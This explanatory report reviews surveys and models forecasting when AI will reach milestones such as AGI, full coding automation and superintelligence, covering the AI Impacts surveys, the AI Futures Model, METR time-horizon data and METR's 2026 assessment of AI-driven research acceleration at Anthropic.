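AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues on the pace of progress. Most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts or pessimists dominated the sample. The combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

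The researchers' 50% date for every occupation being fully automatable was 2116, which is 69 years after their 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see which occupation would be left after the earlier date. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wondered how respondents pictured the decades in between, with AI doing AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while the world carried on as normal.

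Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap between the answers to the two questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider several particular jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling gives a single forecast but doesn't show which question people answered more thoughtfully. If a change of wording can move the date by 69 years, a difference of ten or twenty years between two surveys may be weak evidence about what the respondents believe.

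AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the 50% date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the one for all occupations to 2098. The date for all tasks was now 18 years away, compared with 45 years in the first survey, in 2016. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. It thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled.

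*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that beats 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

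The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is about 2057, halfway between the experts' median and their 75% date, and 24 years after the summit attendees' median.

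The definitions explain only part of this difference. The panel's definition of AGI doesn't require robots, which should make the forecast date earlier, but it does require the system to be on sale, cover every non-physical occupation and convince a majority of the panel. Panellists who think AGI will arrive in 2040 might therefore give a later date, because they expect their colleagues to argue about it for years. Questions that depend on what other panellists will say are also easy to misreport. After readers pointed out that the institute had misdescribed the answers to one such question, it corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and the accompanying report.

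A survey of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026 produced much earlier dates. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that it needed one and that it was at most five years away. Armstrong and Sotala would have classed such a breakthrough as insight, the kind of progress that people predict badly.

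| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Every task; every occupation | 2042; 2098 |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Over 90% of job roles | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts on its panel | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
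| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

Cybernews also asked about superintelligence. About 6% of respondents thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on how fast AI might speed up its own development. Forecasters estimated the chance that a coming two-year period would see as much progress as 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

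### Which groups have forecast best

Past accuracy is one way to choose between groups that disagree. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

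The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. The 2054 estimate was also hard to reconcile with the same survey's forecast that machines would outperform people at every task, presumably including mathematics, by 2042.

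Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributed his early errors partly to assuming that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

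Todd did not score safety researchers as a group. The closest he came was scoring *AI 2027*, which several safety researchers wrote. Events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, making it one of the more accurate forecasts. However, the scenario described the future its authors thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later. It also underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

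Other evidence suggests that the ranking depends on the period and the questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different set of forecasts and found that the medians were mostly close. For example, respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts in a 2022 tournament of 169 participants. The two groups were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

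Success at predicting benchmark scores and AI revenue is weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so someone could have underestimated benchmark scores and still be right that automating most jobs will take decades.

Even so, recent errors in forecasting AI have mostly been underestimates of progress, and the panel's experts made another in the survey that produced the 2050 date. They forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Since the panel keeps underestimating progress over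 months, its AGI date is probably too late as well, though nobody can say by how many years. The summit attendees' date of 2033 fits the recent record better, but their forecasts have not been tested in the same way.

Even the panel's forecasts give only limited support to the premise that superintelligence is far off. The panel put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 80%, and the chance of it arriving by 2039, if it arrives this century, at 25%. Together, these imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. For someone deciding whether to prepare, that probability matters more than whether the median forecast is 2033 or 2057.

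## How forecasters calculate a date

Few survey respondents explain how they reached their dates. Some forecasters write their reasoning as a mathematical model so that others can see which assumptions produce a date and change the ones they doubt. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a detailed model, the AI Futures Model, to replace cruder ones it had published with *AI 2027* that April.

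*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a simpler method, which extends the growth in the leading AI companies' yearly revenue. That revenue was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, so it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The announcement gives this method some weight but admits that there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Other researchers have extended Cotra's biological anchors. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 when he built it, but with newer figures for computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

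The AI Futures Model starts from what AI systems can already do and works forward to the point where they take over AI research.

### The milestones

The group finds "AGI" too vague to forecast, so it tracks narrower milestones.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI |
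| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | It could do the same jobs, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

An Automated Coder has to match the company's whole human coding staff while using only 5% of the company's computing power, so an AI that could write all the code but needed more computing power than that would not qualify.

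One reader objected that no company will ever face the choice in the AC test. A company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would fall behind its rivals, unless AI had already passed the milestone by a wide margin. Two people could therefore disagree for years about whether AC had arrived. Another reader suggested watching for when spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries. The AI Futures Project accepted that the test has weaknesses but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

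### Automating coding

The calculation begins with METR's estimates of how long software tasks take a skilled person. METR then finds the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, its 80% time horizon is three hours. Time horizons have been doubling every few months. The simplest forecast extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.

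That forecast could be too early, because companies may not be able to keep adding chips, money, staff and electricity at the present rate. It could also be too late, because AI is starting to speed up AI research. The group also expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. It argues that some future AI will beat people at coding tasks of every length and so have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

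The model tracks "effective compute", which is the computation used to train the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. It uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then calculates when a leading company will have that much.

1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
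2. Human and AI work add up to a total amount of coding labour. The tasks that AI still does badly hold up the rest, and extra coders working in parallel help less and less. A hundred times as much labour counts as only about ten times the speed.
3. Coding labour and the computing power available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by the researchers' skill at choosing and interpreting them, gives the total research effort.
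5. Research effort makes software more efficient. This raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The last step includes diminishing returns. The growth rate of software efficiency, *S*, equals research effort divided by *S* to the power β. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

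A large increase in code produces a much smaller increase in research. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in code output. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The gain would be smaller still if code and other research work are hard to substitute for each other.

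### Automating research taste

An AI company that no longer needs human programmers still needs people to decide what to try. The group calls this skill research taste. It covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when its taste matches that of the best human.

In the December version, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. As AI improves, it replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is fully automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

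There is little direct evidence about any of these. The group estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. It checked one assumption about human taste with a survey of 12 people and warned readers not to rely on the result. One reader questioned whether taste is a general ability, arguing that researchers learn it from experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, an AI with little computing power for experiments would acquire taste slowly, however clever it was.

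### The feedback that follows

Once AI does all the research, recursive self-improvement no longer depends on people. It speeds up only if the AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In Lifland's middle estimates, research taste doubles after about four doublings of effective compute. If better software supplies all four, further improvements become about 2.4 times harder to find. The company has only twice the taste to find them with, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long. In 38% of his simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the older *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

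The forecast date depends heavily on the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at a ratio of 1.2.

The full model also includes growth in computing power, so a ratio above one does not rule out a quick takeoff. In Lifland's median simulation, superintelligence arrived five years after the Automated Coder. His own median was about two years, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better hardware. He also put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

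Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presents a rival model based mainly on how quickly software efficiency has improved. It starts from AI that can fully automate AI research and estimates that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This sixteenfold range alone leaves much room for disagreement about how long takeoff would last.

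### Measurements and guesses

The group runs the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then. Each forecaster chooses their own ranges and then adjusts the result for whatever they think the model misses.

The group acknowledges that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The table shows some of the most important inputs. Where Kokotajlo and Lifland differed, it gives the middle values they used in April 2026.

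| Input | Basis | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements, plus a judgement about which part of the trend to trust | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Judgement | 1 year | 125 years |
| How quickly research taste improves (higher is faster) | AI's past progress on other measures, plus judgement | 3.0 | 2.1 |

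When a reader asked why his date differed from Kokotajlo's, Lifland replaced Kokotajlo's inputs with his own one at a time. Kokotajlo's middle values gave an Automated Coder in June 2028. Lifland's slower doubling time moved the date to October 2028, and his 125-year requirement moved it to December 2029, a month after the date from his own middle values. That one guess accounted for 14 of the 18 months. Lifland thought they disagreed about how reliable an Automated Coder must be and how to count the length of a project that many people work on at once. Kokotajlo's faster improvement in taste didn't affect the Automated Coder date, but replacing it with Lifland's value lengthened the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

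Forecasters also use judgement to make the final adjustments. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, citing unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August 2026 the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, thought this too confident and lowered it to 60%.

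### Objections to extrapolating task length

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa questioned what a time horizon of several years would mean. An AI with a three-year horizon might need as much feedback on a three-year project as an employee gets from a manager, or it might need less. Kwa thought even a three-year horizon was far longer than an AI would need for coding to stop being the main constraint on research. One of the model's authors agreed that 125 years was "complete overkill" for that purpose and had therefore chosen a lower value. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed this problem among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder.

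Kwa also objected that the assumed shape of the trend largely determines the forecast date. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he pointed out that one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether each doubling gets easier, could move the date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A simplified calculation, separate from the group's model, shows why. It assumes a starting horizon of three hours, a first doubling that takes four months, and a year of 2,000 working hours.

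| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 38 months | 25 months |
| 125 working years | 65 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The required length matters a great deal unless the doublings get faster, in which case the horizon soon passes every possible value. METR's data are not yet enough to show whether they will, since the longest tasks in its collection take a person only about 16 hours. Longer tasks are increasingly expensive to create and to time people on. Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

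Kokotajlo replied to Kwa that a purely exponential trend would move his own Automated Coder date to 2035. He put little weight on that date because it depended on other disputed inputs, such as the required task length. In December 2025 he had calculated 2034 for the same trend, or 2030 if the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had recently. He still preferred a faster-than-exponential trend, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Another reader pointed out that an infinite horizon shows how METR's scale behaves at the top, but does not show that AI will get there any sooner. An author answered that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a system was an Automated Coder. That is reasonable, but it does not establish how long the horizon would have to be.

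A third group of objections concerned the recent acceleration. A reader argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a very small base, and could not keep up that pace once it used most of their computing power. Kokotajlo also thought this was likely. The authors had allowed for it by assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend. But new models stayed on the fast trend, and by April both men had shortened their estimates.

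Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It assumes that people still have to do the tasks AI cannot do, so those tasks limit the speed-up. If AI does half the work instantly, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 99%, research goes a hundred times as fast. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. The model's median date for 99% automation was in 2032, even though Kwa left out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons and kept automation below 100%.

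A developer of the AI Futures Model, commenting on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, found its forecast implausibly confident that 99% automation would happen before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast. Another commenter removed all algorithmic progress from the model and still got 99% automation by 2045, using only growth in computing power and the assumed curve linking it to automation. Although Kwa had removed one doubtful curve, his forecast still relied heavily on this one, which was also doubtful.

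### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a method closer to Kwa's. The group forecasts coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the group subtracts one and assumes the remainder doubles at a fixed interval.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x.

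| Months from August 2026 | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2x |
| 5 | 2 | 3x |
| 10 | 4 | 5x |
| 15 | 8 | 9x |
| 20 | 16 | 17x |
| 25 | 32 | 33x |

For uplift to reach 20x, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is a little over 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows.

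| Changed input | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 32x, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | April 2030 |

The threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months, whereas raising the required task length from 1 year to 125 years delayed it by 14 months. The weak input is now the present level of uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value because a METR study had found uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave a much higher average of 4x.

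METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows how much estimated time savings can vary even within one small organisation. An AI judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff who had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates were between about 1.5 and 13 times the time staff had actually spent. Staff had chosen which work to give to the tool, so the speed-up across all their work was presumably smaller.

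The growth rate is also uncertain. Two Anthropic surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean, so they aren't directly comparable. The later survey also covered an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. The group corrected for that, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

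The full model now combines forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue, with the most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three forecasts, which share most of their equations. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before choosing his uplift inputs.

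### How the dates have moved

The table gives the median dates of the two forecasters who have been with the project throughout. The April 2025 entries in the coding rows are for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster and milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, full coding automation | 2028 | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
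| Lifland, full coding automation | 2030 | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 |

The dates became later in 2025 mainly because the group rebuilt its model and corrected the calculation, with new evidence playing a smaller part. With Lifland's middle values, the old model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI would help. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. Revised estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend, added the remaining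 year.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its earlier forecast dates mostly to coding agents improving faster than the group had expected. METR had revised its tests, and newly tested models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut his required time horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

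Other forecasters changed their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch, which compared several of them, found that the forecasting site Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later during 2025, while only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Because forecasters read one another's work and watch the same benchmarks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

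The August update moved the medians for an Automated Coder earlier again and added Halstead's first forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

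The forecasters agree closely on the earliest plausible dates but differ widely on the latest. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval is a little over three years wide and Lifland's is 43 years wide.

The intervals for superintelligence are wider because they also include uncertainty about takeoff. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's interval ran from 2027 to 2195. Lifland's interval for an Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Superintelligence comes after an Automated Coder in the model, so his 90% date for superintelligence had to be 2085 or later. Their medians had moved by one to four years since the previous April, which is small compared with either interval.

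### Checking *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* calculates a date another way, through a scenario. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed AI's development all the way through. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence during 2027, the year the group considered most likely.

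Kokotajlo had already written a scenario in 2021 for the following five years, and much of it came true, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some events happened earlier than he predicted. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast events moved relative to the scenario. Overall, they moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

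| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. Coding uplift scored badly largely because the group had overestimated it at the start. The AI Futures Project conceded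 in a reply to a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were accurate. Coding agents became far more useful, while agents for everyday errands attracted few users. But the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine.

The group turned the grade into a forecast by lengthening the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 32 months. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 49 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

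By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026. It describes China merging its AI companies into a national project, which had not happened. Public concern about AI had also grown less than predicted on the survey the group tracked, though the group suspected the survey was a poor measure.

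These grades cover only the approach to full coding automation. The scenario's boldest prediction is that superintelligence follows within a year, and there is no comparable event to check it against. Kokotajlo trusted the AI Futures Model's takeoff forecast less than its date for an Automated Coder. In December 2025 he expected little evidence about takeoff in the coming year and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the value of any single input.

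## Why many safety researchers moved their dates to 2027 in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Five days later, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, one of them, Lifland, had a median date of January 2030 for full coding automation, an earlier milestone. Several other prominent researchers also warned that superintelligence could be close. But figures OpenAI published later in November suggest a much smaller speed-up, and critics dispute the size and cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

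### What METR found at Anthropic

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

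METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was less sure of this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

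AI was mostly helping human researchers, and it could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two of the interviews. One researcher recalled that coding a single idea could take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, the researchers now tried far more ideas. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so the 80% is METR's judgement, not a measurement.

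Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the results.

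Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

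A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones objected that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. There were also questions about METR's independence. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission for this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. This leaves readers relying heavily on the judgement of a small team, though none of it shows that the conclusions are wrong.

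One sign suggests that the private evidence pointed to more acceleration than the public evidence did. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI accelerated its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

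### What the index measures

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. The score has no natural unit, such as hours or dollars, so researchers mainly look at how many points the best models gain each year. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule holds, a company whose models gain points twice as fast will see their time horizon double in half the time.

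Anthropic's models have gained points about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, which affects how many points separate moderately hard tasks from very hard ones, and therefore how fast the models appear to improve. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

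The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change in the rate.

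### From a doubling to a 1.7x speed-up

The AI Futures Project estimated from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the total acceleration. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, it has gained 0.9 of the old rate. AI's 80% share of that gain is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.72 times the old one.

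The result depends heavily on both inputs. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other estimates and for a case in which AI caused only half the acceleration.

| Estimate of total acceleration | AI caused 80% | AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08x | 1.05x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.32x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 2.9x (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52x | 1.95x |

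The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The main estimate is well above that range. The figure for all developers' models is close to 1.3, and falls within that range if AI caused only half the acceleration.

Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires making each researcher more than 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt has proposed that software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, it takes about 2.6 times as much labour to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which AI assistance does not directly provide. If half of all progress comes from that source and continues at its old rate, software progress must become 2.4 times as fast to make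 overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This takes almost five times as much labour.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in six ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
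| Extend the change in how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple takeoff model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

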